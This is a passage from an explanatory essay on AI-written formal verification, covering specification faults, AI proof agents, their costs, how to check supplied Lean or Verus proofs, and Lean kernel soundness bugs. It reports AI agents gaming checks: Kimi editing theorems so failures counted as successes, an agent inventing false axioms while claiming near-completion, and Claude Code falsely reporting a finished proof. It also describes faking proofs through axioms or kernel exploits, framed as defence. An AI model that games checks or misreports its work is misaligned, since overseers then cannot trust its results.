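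June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, two of the researchers behind the verified operating system kernel seL4, have warned that machine-written specifications can give a false sense of security. *CLEVER* shows that human-written specifications can do the same. Its human-written references had more faults than the models' specifications, at least by the measure above, yet Claude Code wrote programs and proved them correct for 34 of the 81 problems with a flawed reference or supporting definition. It succeeded in 13 of the 17 cases where the flaw made the specification too weak, compared with 21 of 64 for the other flaws. A weak specification is easier to satisfy, so a finished proof does not show that the specification was right.

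Models can also change the theorem they are asked to prove. In early runs, Kimi often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem, and some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes. Sosso and colleagues then had their software restore the original text. A board that has approved a specification should likewise keep its own copy and accept only a proof of exactly that text.

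An AI system can serve as an independent reviewer. GPT-5.4 and Kimi between them also found fault with 77 of the 81 problems that Claude Code had flagged, although all three systems had the same instructions and tools. Earlier property-based testing by another group had flagged only 18 problems. Writing a specification is also cheap. Claude Code's attempts on these tasks cost a median of $0.25 each.

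People still have to approve the result. The co-operative's specification fits on half a page, but a large project requires far more reading. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used a human-guided agent to write specifications for the library behind the messaging service Signal. Users have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor works, on which about 6.5 million lines of proof depend.

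### The dispute over libcrux

In 2026 the companies Cryspen and Symbolic Software argued in public about what "formally verified" had meant for libcrux, Cryspen's cryptographic library, which has proofs for some of its parts. Symbolic Software, which audits cryptography, started the dispute on 5 February with *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026). It reported faults in Cryspen's libraries and objected to advertising that promised "the highest level of assurance".

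Cryspen's chief research scientist replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He writes that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that libcrux is still a pre-release, and that its unverified parts need ordinary review and testing. He acknowledges two recent bugs, one of his own in fallback code that never ran on his test machines and another in an unverified wrapper around older code. He adds that no one had yet found a bug in the verified code and that Cryspen had begun to revise its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

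Symbolic Software responded with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* ("CE Labs" is the post's name for Cryspen). The post describes two errors in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys, and a false statement in a proof. It also accuses Cryspen of blocking Symbolic Software's account and closing its proposed fixes, then adopting them under the chief executive's name. Bhargavan's reply asks reviewers to work constructively and be patient, but doesn't discuss these accusations. A further post, *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026), reports two faults in running code for digital signatures and another wrong specification.

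Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, Symbolic Software's research paper on the case, counts thirteen vulnerabilities and sorts them by where they lay:

| Location | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code | 9 | A byte-order fault that made decryption fail in Signal; a counter that could wrap around and reuse a value meant for one use; two departures from the signature standard |
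| Specifications and proofs | 4 | A wrong constant and a missing step in ML-KEM; a false statement about number sizes; a wrong rule for multiplication in the signature code |

The nine faults in unverified code fit Bhargavan's account. They could do real harm, but no proof had covered the code they were in.

The wrong constant is a good example of a specification error. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, one adds half of N, divides, and drops the remainder. The specification divides by a power of two, 2^d, but adds 1,664, which is half of 3,329, the divisor in a neighbouring formula. With d = 1, it turns an input of 0 into 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software writes that the result is wrong for every input at all five settings of d that it lists. By direct calculation, that is true for four of them, but at d = 11 the result is wrong for 640 of the 2,048 inputs. Testing the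 specification on an input of 0 would have exposed the mistake at the other four settings.

In the other ML-KEM error, the specification omits a conversion, so it adds numbers in two incompatible forms, like adding pounds to euros. By Symbolic Software's own account, the running code was correct in both cases. The English comment beside the missing step was also correct, so a back-translator who relied on it would have missed the error.

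The proof should have failed here, because correct code can't match a wrong specification. According to Symbolic Software, nobody noticed because the build settings made the proof tool accept the relevant modules without checking them. The false statement that numbers of up to 12 bits fit into one bit went unnoticed for a similar reason. The tool skipped slow modules by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that turned the check on. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the module's correctness as verified.

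The two accounts conflict on this point. Bhargavan writes that Cryspen must re-verify all the code before merging any proposed change. But he wrote before Symbolic Software published the specification and proof errors, so he wasn't responding to the evidence about skipped checks. His statement about bugs in verified code may still hold for the running programs, since they stayed correct despite the two ML-KEM specification errors. It doesn't hold for the whole body of specifications and proofs that Cryspen's claims depended on.

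Bhargavan reports that the specifications of HACL*, an older library he worked on, needed correcting twice in nine years, though bugs in its unverified parts were more common. Some of the libcrux faults now have fixes. VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* lists repairs to key checking, key generation and error handling. Kobeissi finds the same types of failure in libcrux and Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The projects differ in how carefully they document what they have verified, whether they routinely run the proofs, and how clearly they tell users what the guarantees don't cover.

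## Producing the proof, and what it costs now

Once the board has a specification, someone has to prove that the gate's code meets it. The best-known example of how much work this used to take is the seL4 kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls the computer's memory and hardware. As of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle. Kleppmann converts this to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. At that rate, a payment gate of 100 lines would take 50 working days and cost €30,000 at an assumed €600 a day.

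The seL4 team reports that about nine of the 20 person-years went into proof tools, libraries and other groundwork, and eleven into the proof of the kernel itself. Much of the work in such a proof is finding invariants, facts that stay true whatever the program does, and showing that every operation preserves them. "The month's total never exceeds the cap" is an invariant of the gate. A kernel has many invariants that depend on one another, so changing one can break the proofs of others. The CompCert compiler took less labour, about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

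### How a model and a proof checker work together

A language model can now do much of this work in a loop with the checker:

1. Translate the program into the proof tool's language, or annotate it in place.
2. Split the claim into lemmas, smaller statements that together imply it.
3. Write a proof of one lemma and run the checker.
4. If the checker rejects it, read the error and repair the proof or the lemma.
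5. Repeat until every lemma passes, then check the whole program again.

The gate's monthly cap makes a small example. A version of the gate that tracks only the month's total looks like this in Lean:

```
def step (S a C : Int) : Int :=
  if 0 < a ∧ S + a ≤ C then S + a else S
```

S is the total so far, a is the amount of the next payment, C is the cap, and the result is the new total. The model states a lemma, that the new total is never above the cap, and tries to prove it:

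```
theorem cap_kept (S a C : Int) : step S a C ≤ C := by
  unfold step
  split
  · omega
  · omega
```

The last four lines are instructions to Lean. `unfold` replaces `step` with its definition, `split` separates the two branches of the "if", and `omega` is a built-in procedure for simple integer arithmetic. The first `omega` succeeds because in that branch the gate has tested that S + a ≤ C. The second fails because in that branch the gate has refused the payment, so the total is still S, and Lean reports that it can't derive S ≤ C.

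Lean is right to complain, because the lemma is false. If the total somehow stood at €41,000 beforehand, the gate would refuse the payment and the total would stay at €41,000, above the cap of €40,000. The model therefore adds an assumption, h, that the total was within the cap before the request:

```
theorem cap_kept (S a C : Int) (h : S ≤ C) : step S a C ≤ C := by
```

The same four lines now pass, but the model still has to show that the new assumption holds before every request. It holds because the total starts each month at zero and, by the lemma, no request can take the total above the cap.

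The model can safely rewrite a lemma like this one because it is only an intermediate step in the proof. If the model added an assumption that didn't hold, the last part of the proof would fail. But the board's rule must stay exactly as the board approved it.

People still guide the loop in most projects. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a coding agent that completes many complex proof steps alone but needs an expert to manage the proof as a whole.

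### Solvers and proof assistants

Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are proof assistants. The author supplies the steps of the argument, with procedures such as `omega` to fill in routine ones. Verus and Dafny rely more on automatic solvers. In Verus, which works on programs in the language Rust, the author writes what each function requires and what it ensures, and the tool turns this into logical formulas for a solver called Z3. The cap lemma becomes part of the program:

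```
fn step(s: i64, a: i64, c: i64) -> (t: i64)
    requires 0 <= s <= c,
    ensures t <= c,
{
    if a > 0 && a <= c - s { s + a } else { s }
}
```

This version needs no written proof, because the solver finds one. It also guards against overflow, which the Lean version hides. The type `i64` holds whole numbers of up to 64 bits, so its largest value in cents is about €92 quadrillion. If the programmer wrote the test as `s + a <= c`, a very large amount could push the sum past that limit and turn it into a negative number, which is below any cap. Verus would reject code written that way. Lean's `Int` has no largest value, so a careless translation removes the fault, and the proof is then about a slightly different program from the one that runs.

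Solvers are harder to work with than proof assistants when they fail. No procedure can decide every problem that involves multiplying unknown numbers, for instance, so a solver tries heuristics until it finds a proof or reaches its resource limit. If it reaches the limit, the author may not learn which step was too hard. A proof assistant usually requires more text but points to the step that failed. Users of solver-based tools must also trust the solver, a much larger program than Lean's kernel.

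### Results on Rust code

Most evaluations give the model a specification and ask only for the proof. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) took 849 such tasks from eight open-source Rust systems that people had already verified with Verus. It tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with agent designs suited to each model's strengths. The best combination of model and agent design completed over 80% of the tasks. Models may have seen some of the existing proofs in training, but the best combination also completed over 90% of a further set of tasks that human experts had not yet finished. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so current models can probably do better.

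Verifying a whole library is harder than completing separate tasks, because its specifications and proofs depend on one another across many files. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a pipeline for production cryptographic code in Rust, built by Runtime Verification, the company that analysed the KelpDAO theft. The translation tools Charon and Aeneas, or an alternative called Hax, turn the Rust into Lean. Two mathematical libraries supply the definitions that the code should match. Commercial AI provers from Harmonic and Logical Intelligence then work on the proofs. The translators become part of the trusted base, since a mistranslation would leave the real program unproved.

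The most detailed price is for CryptoProver, an AI tool that verified curve25519-dalek, a library of elliptic-curve arithmetic used by the messaging service Signal. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) is the original account of the work. Inc. Russia reported that the verification took half a day and cost less than $500, when the same job had earlier taken three specialists five months. It wrongly said that the tool had verified Signal's protocol, the exchange of messages by which two phones agree on keys.

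CryptoProver is a control program around Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It gives the agent one module at a time, runs Verus after each round of edits, and accepts the round only if mechanical checks confirm that the agent has not changed anything it was supposed to leave alone. The researchers supplied contracts specifying what the library's public functions must do, along with definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms (statements that Verus accepts without proof). The agent wrote everything else needed to prove that the functions meet their contracts.

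The run with Claude Fable 5 took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees. Verus then confirmed 2,031 checks with no errors, the executable code was unchanged, and all 48 axioms came from the supplied library. During the run, the agent found a counterexample to one of its intermediate statements and corrected the statement, as in the cap example. Its proofs had about half as many lines as the human ones and shared few lemmas with them, so it had not simply reproduced the earlier work.

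In a separate run, the researchers kept all the specifications, removed the proofs from the whole library, including the arithmetic facts, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to restore them. It closed 1,430 of 1,433 gaps for $748.02. The remaining three were among eight that the human proof had also left open. During the main pass, half of the gaps took about 1.1 minutes or less each, but the hardest took 30 to 60 minutes, often without success.

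Sun and colleagues also verified a smaller target at far lower cost. It was the library's previously unverified implementation of the cipher ChaCha20. After the researchers wrote the specification themselves and validated it, Opus 4.8 produced the proofs in one 15-minute round for $4.14. The proofs cover only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions for particular processors.

These proofs show only that the code computes what its contracts specify, not that the cryptography is secure or that the code takes the same time for every key.

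### Proofs about compiled code

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem published their work on 123 libraries, the largest set of machine-written proofs mentioned so far. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic's original account, presents the work as evidence that verification no longer needs years of expert effort.

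Each fuzz test feeds generated input into a library through an entry point. Claude turned the existing tests into specifications and then proved 239 entry points safe for every input the specifications cover. Rocq checked the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for inputs under 64 MB.

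The proofs exposed faults that years of fuzzing had missed. The news site RBC-Ukraine, citing the magazine Interesting Engineering, describes a fault in an image decoder that appears only with nearly 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. The model also repaired faults and produced new proofs for the corrected software.

The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions that the processor executes. They therefore don't rely on the compiler being correct, because a proof would fail if the compiler had introduced a crash. But the instructions are for RISC-V, a processor design that few ordinary office computers use. A co-operative that runs the same library on an Intel or ARM processor has a different compiled file, which the proof doesn't cover. RBC-Ukraine adds that the programs are single-threaded (they do one thing at a time), include all their libraries in one file, and run in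 a mathematical model of Linux. The proof therefore doesn't cover faults that arise only when two requests overlap or only when real Linux differs from the model.

The property is also weaker than the one proved for curve25519-dalek. It doesn't rule out a payment to the wrong person, but it is most of what the co-operative needs from the software that opens invoice files.

### Why the prices do not form one curve

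| Project | What the proof covers | Size | Machine time | Human time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | A C compiler is correct | 42,000 lines of Rocq | — | About 3 person-years | — |
| seL4, 2009 | A kernel meets its specification | 8,700 lines of C | — | 20 person-years | — |
| VeruSAGE-Bench, 2025 | Over 80% of 849 separate proof tasks | Tasks from eight Rust systems | — | — | — |
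| curve25519-dalek with Fable 5, 2026 | Public functions meet their contracts | Four main modules | 11.4 hours | — | $466.99 |
| curve25519-dalek with Opus 4.8, 2026 | The same | The same | 62.3 hours | — | $856.55 |
| ChaCha20, 2026 | Portable code meets the published standard | 13 verified items | 15 minutes | — | $4.14 |
| Anthropic and Theorem, 2026 | 239 entry points never crash on inputs under 64 MB | 123 libraries, 180 million lines of proof | — | — | — |

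A dash marks a missing figure. The money column contains only fees for the model, and the human time column contains only working time.

The 20 person-years for seL4 and the $467 for CryptoProver measure different things, so they don't show that proofs have become thousands of times cheaper. The seL4 total includes the groundwork the team had to do first, whereas CryptoProver started with an existing verifier, contracts, arithmetic facts and a list of modules in the order to prove them. Sun and colleagues also warn against comparing CryptoProver's 11.4 hours directly with the earlier five months. The five months are calendar time, not hours worked, and the 11.4 hours began only after people had prepared all the inputs. The researchers expect a large saving in human effort but did not measure it.

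The length of a proof is an equally poor guide. RBC-Ukraine reports that Anthropic's typical proof is about 600,000 lines long. That is three times the length of the whole seL4 proof, for a much weaker property. Machine-written proofs about individual processor instructions can be very long, and nobody has to read them.

The two curve25519-dalek rows are the closest to a fair comparison, because the task was the same. Fable 5 completed it for a little over half the other model's cost and in less than a fifth of the time. But each model finished the task once, and Sun and colleagues call their results proof that such runs are possible, not estimates of average performance. They had also tuned their tool on this library and chosen two libraries that suited the experiment, so verifying an unfamiliar library could cost considerably more.

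The recent results all come from people who built or chose the systems they tested, and some have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells Claude, and Theorem sells verification. Sun has joined &Truth, a verification company that has raised $70 million, according to Inc. Russia, and the paper lists the company among her affiliations. An outsider can rerun the checker on a published proof, so a commercial interest is little reason to doubt that the proof is valid. The cost and the amount of human help are harder to confirm afterwards.

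Theorem reports translating all 1,276 statements of a logic textbook from Rocq to Lean, with verification, in about two person-days instead of an estimated 2.75 person-years, a speed-up of 350 times. That speed-up is relative to an estimate, because nobody did the work the slower way. The translation also started from precise statements, which a community usually lacks.

### What the headline figures leave out

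The first omission is human preparation. Before the $4.14 ChaCha20 run could begin, people had to turn a published standard into a formal specification. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct let the model draft the definitions and theorem statements for one of its own papers and then write the proofs largely unaided, under human supervision. Succinct says that without AI, even experts often need ten times as long to formalise a proof as to write it on paper. The co-operative has a half-page specification, so it would need little preparation, but someone would still have to connect the seven conditions to the code.

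Failed runs can cost more than the successful one. Before the $467 result, Sun and colleagues made 24 runs with an early version of CryptoProver, which took 52.2 hours and cost $1,452. The agent reported that it had completed 97.1% of the work, but a manual audit found that 11 of its proofs depended on axioms it had invented, ten of them false. Under one false axiom, any bytes were the correct compressed form of any point on the curve. This is like proving that the co-operative's gate enforces the cap by assuming that every total is below it. Five other proofs passed their own checks but broke proofs elsewhere.

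The agent's instructions had forbidden both kinds of fault, but the only rule that held throughout was a ban on changing the specification, which software enforced after every round. The researchers traced the invented axioms to very long sessions, in which the agent had to keep rereading its earlier work. In new sessions, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45. CryptoProver now starts each attempt in a new session and enforces eight rules automatically.

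Those additions save money and prevent false claims. When the researchers gave the main task to Claude Code with Fable 5 but without CryptoProver, it stopped after 7.42 hours and $1,117.17 and reported that it had finished. Seven errors remained, five of which prevented the program from compiling. A buyer who relied on that report would have paid more than twice as much as with CryptoProver, for an unfinished proof.

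Computing adds another cost, usually a smaller one. In the proof-only run, Verus accounted for 19% of the active time and the agent for the rest, so faster hardware would have helped only a little. Running several agents at once helps more. Verus can check a lemma before the lemmas it relies on have been proved, and Sun and colleagues used this to cut a 74-minute workload to 23 minutes with four agents. But when they divided 23 lemmas from one file among several agents, 11 passed separately and the recombined file failed, because some proofs relied on one another in a circle. The last step of the loop therefore checks everything together.

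A large development in the Rocq proof assistant may need so much memory that a machine with 64 GB can run only one agent at a time. Recompiling a big file after each attempt can take more than a minute, but tools that let the model check one step at a time reduce that wait to seconds.

The buyer of a proof also has to keep paying for tests. According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, who heads Antithesis, said his company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and its own tests still found more faults in the verified code. Antithesis sells testing, so Wilson has a commercial interest in this claim.

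### Repairing proofs after changes

A proof holds for one version of the code, and someone has to repair it when the code changes. How much work this takes depends on what changed. A library may have one proof that its design is secure and another that its C code follows the design. A change to the C code affects the second proof, while a change to the shared specification can affect both. Apple verified a cryptographic library, but according to Inc. Russia its specialists have to be cautious about updates because the audits take so long. This is a drawback for security software because a delayed update can leave a known fault unfixed.

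A change to the prover can break a proof even when the code stays the same. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code for moving data safely between areas of memory, which he proved seven years earlier in SPARK, a language designed for verification. Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which develops SPARK tools. The code is still correct, but the latest prover uses different heuristics and can no longer find the proof. He knew how to fix this: run the prover, find the failed checks, allow more time and add hints where needed. He kept postponing the work because it would have taken several days.

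He eventually gave the job to an AI agent, which he considers well suited to such work because the code already contained its specification and much of the reasoning behind the proof. The agent also had his original article explaining the method. Repairing a well-documented proof is therefore likely to be much easier than writing a new one.

Machine-written proofs may need more frequent repairs. In the proof-only run, the agent called the solver's procedure for multiplying unknown numbers 409 times, compared with 92 in the human proof. In one file, the human proof splits a long multiplication into many small steps and checks each one, while the agent left large parts of it to the solver. The agent's version was shorter and passed, but a new version of the solver could fail on one of those large steps without showing which part caused the failure. Sun and colleagues leave open whether such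 proofs will remain maintainable as the library changes.

If generating proofs becomes cheap enough, replacing a broken proof may cost less than repairing it. Anthropic's model already does something similar when it repairs a fault and proves the new version. Replacing proofs works only while a capable model is available at an acceptable price, and whoever pays has to budget for a new proof each time the code or the prover changes.

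The model's fee might matter little for the co-operative. In an invented budget, the company's specialist charges €600 a day and spends a day and a half connecting the specification to the code and half a day reviewing the result. The model and computer time, including failed runs, cost €60, which brings the setup cost to €1,260. If repairs then take one day a year, the proof costs an average of €852 a year over five years. That is less than half of the €2,000 assumed earlier, but still more than the €300 a year that the proof is worth to the co-operative once it has property-based tests. A free model would lower the average by only €12, whereas halving repair time would lower it by €300.

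## Checking a proof that someone else supplies

Suppose the company now sends the co-operative its payment gate with a proof attached. Nobody on the board can follow the proof, and the company wants to keep the contract. Computer scientists worked on the same problem in the 1990s, for computers that had to run programs from strangers.

### The supplier proves and the recipient checks

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for an operating system kernel to accept programs from untrusted sources without checking them as they run. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) explains the method in more detail. The recipient publishes a safety policy, the rules that any program must obey. The supplier compiles its program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends both the program and the proof. The recipient runs a small program to check the proof,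 and can then run the supplier's program as often as it likes without further checks.

The method ties the proof to the program through a formula called the verification condition. Supplier and recipient each compute it from the program and the policy, and if the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. For the gate's monthly cap, with total S, payment a and cap C, it has two parts:

- Released payment: if a > 0 and S + a ≤ C, then S + a ≤ C.
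- Refused payment: if S ≤ C and the gate's test fails, then S ≤ C.

Both are plainly true. If someone alters the gate so that it pays even when its test fails, the part for refused payments ends in S + a ≤ C, because the recipient computes the formula from the program it received. That part is false for some payments, so it has no valid proof. If the proof still passes after a change to the program, the altered program also obeys the policy.

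Checking a supplied proof suits a customer with little money. The supplier does the expensive work described in the previous section once per version, however many customers it has, and each customer only has to run the checker.

The customer still has to trust the software that computes the formula, and that software can be large. *AGORA* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites a system for Java where it had 23,000 lines. A later variant, foundational proof-carrying code, relies on basic logic instead, but according to *AGORA* it works only for systems based on types. Users of the Rust-to-Lean translators in the previous section have to trust them in the same way.

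### A procedure for one volunteer

The co-operative needs a technical volunteer who can use a command line and is willing to learn to read Lean statements. The times below are rough estimates for a first check of a proof as small as the gate's.

| Step | What it catches | Time | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the theorem and its assumptions | A proof of a weaker or different rule | 90 min | Reading Lean statements; knowing the board's rule |
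| Match it to the exact code version | A proof about an older or simplified program | 30 min | Comparing files |
| Rebuild in a clean environment | Files that pass only on the supplier's machine | 30 min | Linux command line |
| List the axioms | Claims the supplier assumed without proof | 5 min | One command |
| Look for unfinished steps | Gaps in the proof | 10 min | One command or a text search |
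| Run a second checker | Many faults in the first checker | 60 min | Installing software |
| Record the result | Confusion later about what was checked | 15 min | Clear writing |

The total is four hours, or €320 at the €80 an hour assumed earlier for expert checking. Unless the volunteer works unpaid, checking even a free proof would cost slightly more in the first year than the €300 the proof saves the co-operative. Checking a new version with the same theorem might take an hour.

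The volunteer should read the supplied files in a plain text viewer, because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, by Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, warns that building a malicious library can compromise the computer, after which no further check can be trusted.

The earlier lemma about the cap has the assumption `(h : S ≤ C)`, which means that the total starts within the cap. The volunteer has to confirm that the real gate meets every such assumption. If the assumption were `(h : C < C)`, the proof would pass but the theorem would never apply, because no number is less than itself. The volunteer also has to check the definitions. If the function that adds up a supplier's payments over the past 30 days always returned zero, the €5,000 limit would apply to each invoice separately, and split bills would get through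 again.

To check the code version, the volunteer computes a cryptographic hash of the supplied code (a short fingerprint that changes if any character does) and compares it with the hash of the version in the contract. If the code is in Rust, the volunteer also reruns the translator and compares its output with the definitions in the proof.

A valid proof can be about the wrong problem. Philipp found an example in Sundance, a new solver that writes proofs of its answers. He gave it the assumption x = 1, an instruction to withdraw that assumption, and then the assumption x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and correctly proved that x can't be both 1 and 2, although only x = 2 was still assumed.

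For a clean rebuild, the volunteer should use a freshly installed Linux machine, possibly one rented for an hour, with an official copy of Lean and none of the company's compiled files. The volunteer should also check that the build settings include every module, since libcrux's settings skipped some.

**Axioms and unfinished steps.** In Lean, the command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes without proof. The standard axioms `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` are harmless. If `sorryAx` appears, some step is unfinished. `Lean.trustCompiler` means the proof relies on the result of compiled code, which Lean's external checkers can't confirm. Any other name is an assumption that someone added.

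For a Verus proof, the volunteer searches the code for words such as `assume` and `admit`, which make Verus accept a claim without proof. The search has to cover every file. In Philipp's tests, a scanning tool missed both an `assume` in a file with an unusual extension and another kind of bypass split across two lines.

Lean FRO's tool comparator combines the rebuild, the list of axioms and Lean's own check. The volunteer writes the board's theorem in one file, with the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof, and the company supplies another file with the same theorem and a real proof. According to its documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool builds both files in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine, and exports the results as data. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the two theorems and all the definitions they use match, rejects any axiom the volunteer hasn't permitted,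 and passes the proof to Lean's kernel. It can also use a second, independent checker, Nanoda, but the volunteer has to turn this on because the sample configuration leaves it off.

The volunteer's file must include the gate's code. If it leaves the gate for the company to define, comparator doesn't check whether the definition is the intended one. If the cap theorem is the only requirement, the company could supply a gate that refuses every payment.

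Lean FRO recommends comparator for high-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes, and treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious. The co-operative should use comparator too, because a model probably wrote the proof and the company could lose a contract.

Installing a second checker will take longer than running it, because checking the gate's proof would probably take seconds. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an outside reviewer ran Nanoda on a proof of more than 17 million lines, which took about 27 minutes and 42 seconds.

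The volunteer records the hash, the theorem, the list of axioms, the version of each checker and the complete output. A summary isn't enough. Philipp describes two measurements in which a rejected certificate seemed to pass because of a mistake in how the test read the result. If someone later finds a fault in a checker, the full record also shows which proofs to check again. Other communities could use the record through a public registry.

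### The Lean and Nanoda faults of July 2026

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody had proved or disproved it when, on 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof in Lean, made with AI assistance. The disproof had no unfinished steps, and Lean accepted it.

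The disproof was false and exploited a fault in Lean's kernel. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explained the fault in a postmortem quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction, and reported it. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" that the co-operative's gate never exceeds its cap.

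Lean's kernel has to check every part of a definition. For certain nested data types, it built an auxiliary type that left out any parameter the data fields didn't mention, and it never checked what that parameter contained. An attacker could put an ill-formed expression there and derive a contradiction from it. Lean's ordinary input stage would have caught the expression, so the attacker needed a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura calls this a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

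Chris Bailey wrote Nanoda, an independent version of the kernel, in Rust. Nanoda checked the part that Lean skipped, but a week-old version still accepted Kumar's file because of an unrelated fault. That version didn't verify a type name in expressions that extract one field from a larger piece of data, and Kumar's file put such an expression in the place that Lean never inspected. Jeremy Chen had reported the Nanoda fault, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report about Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

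Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix, and the new version came out the same day. Lean FRO's release note, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), says that the attack worked even through comparator, and urges anyone who checks potentially malicious proofs to update Nanoda as well.

De Moura concludes that a second checker still helps, because the false proof needed two distinct faults, but users need current versions of both. Anyone who ran the latest Nanoda on 25 July would have seen it reject the file. The protection may still be weaker than a simple calculation suggests. If each checker wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only one in a million. But an attacker can search for a proof that fools both, and AI models make that search easier.

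The mistakes aren't always independent either, although Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean because its developers had copied the relevant design. Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* describes a different kernel fault, for which Nanoda accepted the same false proof as Lean. Lean FRO believes this second fault did not affect lean4lean. Running current versions of all three checkers would probably have exposed both faults, since at least one would have rejected each false proof.

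Finding such a fault is no longer rare. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), released on 22 July, fixed another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparator already protected its users from this fault.

Another defence is to prove the checker correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports proofs about parts of Lean's kernel and exposed one soundness bug, since fixed. Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to a joint statement by Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the statement, which concerns the same 17-million-line proof that the outside reviewer checked. The two groups also confirmed that the proof was of the right theorem, and ran their checks on exported data to avoid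 malicious code in the source files.

### What lies below a proof

A compiled Lean program relies on Lean's runtime, C++ code that handles tasks such as reserving memory. No proof about the program covers the runtime. The memory error mentioned earlier, which Gopinathan describes on his site kirancodes.me, was in the runtime.

Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, the compression library Gopinathan tested, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. Claude ran the tests. Gopinathan first removed the proofs and documentation, which might have led Claude to give up by showing that the code was verified. Claude started 16 fuzzers, which ran the software about 106 million times in roughly 19 hours and found no memory faults in the verified code.

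The error in the runtime occurs when it calculates how much memory to reserve. To store n bytes, it reserves n + 24, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. A 156-byte file can falsely list the size of its contents as 2^64 − 1 bytes. The sum is then 2^64 + 23, which is too large for a 64-bit number, so it wraps around to 23. The program then reads data into a space far too small for it, and the data can overwrite other memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this error.

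The other fault was in the code that reads archive headers. It passed on the size claimed in the header without comparing it with the size of the file, so the program ran out of memory and stopped. A volunteer could have anticipated this gap by reading the theorem, which covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker can send any file. But the theorem would not have revealed the runtime fault, so the co-operative still needs to fuzz the finished program.

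A fault below the kernel can also make a false proof look checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor displaying its usual check marks for a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of text, and it was present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. If the company sent the board a screenshot of a check mark, it would therefore be poor evidence.

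### Zero-trust formal methods

In his November 2026 paper, Philipp applies this suspicion to the whole process of producing software. He takes the term "zero trust" from network security, where a system gives no component access just because of its location in the network. His AI agents mostly run Claude Opus 5.5, and he assumes that any of them may be wrong or may cheat to pass a check.

A person decides what to build and reviews each specification, while other agents look for counterexamples. The system then freezes the specification so that the agents writing the program can't change it. Before new work enters the project, a separate agent rebuilds it from scratch and reruns every test, because an agent's report on its own work doesn't count as evidence.

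With this system, Philipp built checkers for the answers of several kinds of solver. One aim was to remove the need for Verus users to trust its solver, z3. Philipp extended z3 to write a certificate whenever it reports that no counterexample exists. For most certificates, two separately written checkers must accept the result, one proved correct in Isabelle and a faster one proved correct in Verus.

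The checkers certified all 3,726 solver queries from 20 Rust packages, including the queries Verus had used to verify the checkers. This took about 22 minutes on one laptop, slightly less than Verus took for the original verification. But all 20 packages came from Philipp or his agents, so the result doesn't show how much of other people's code the checkers could handle.

| Removed from the trusted base | Still in the trusted base |
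|---|---|
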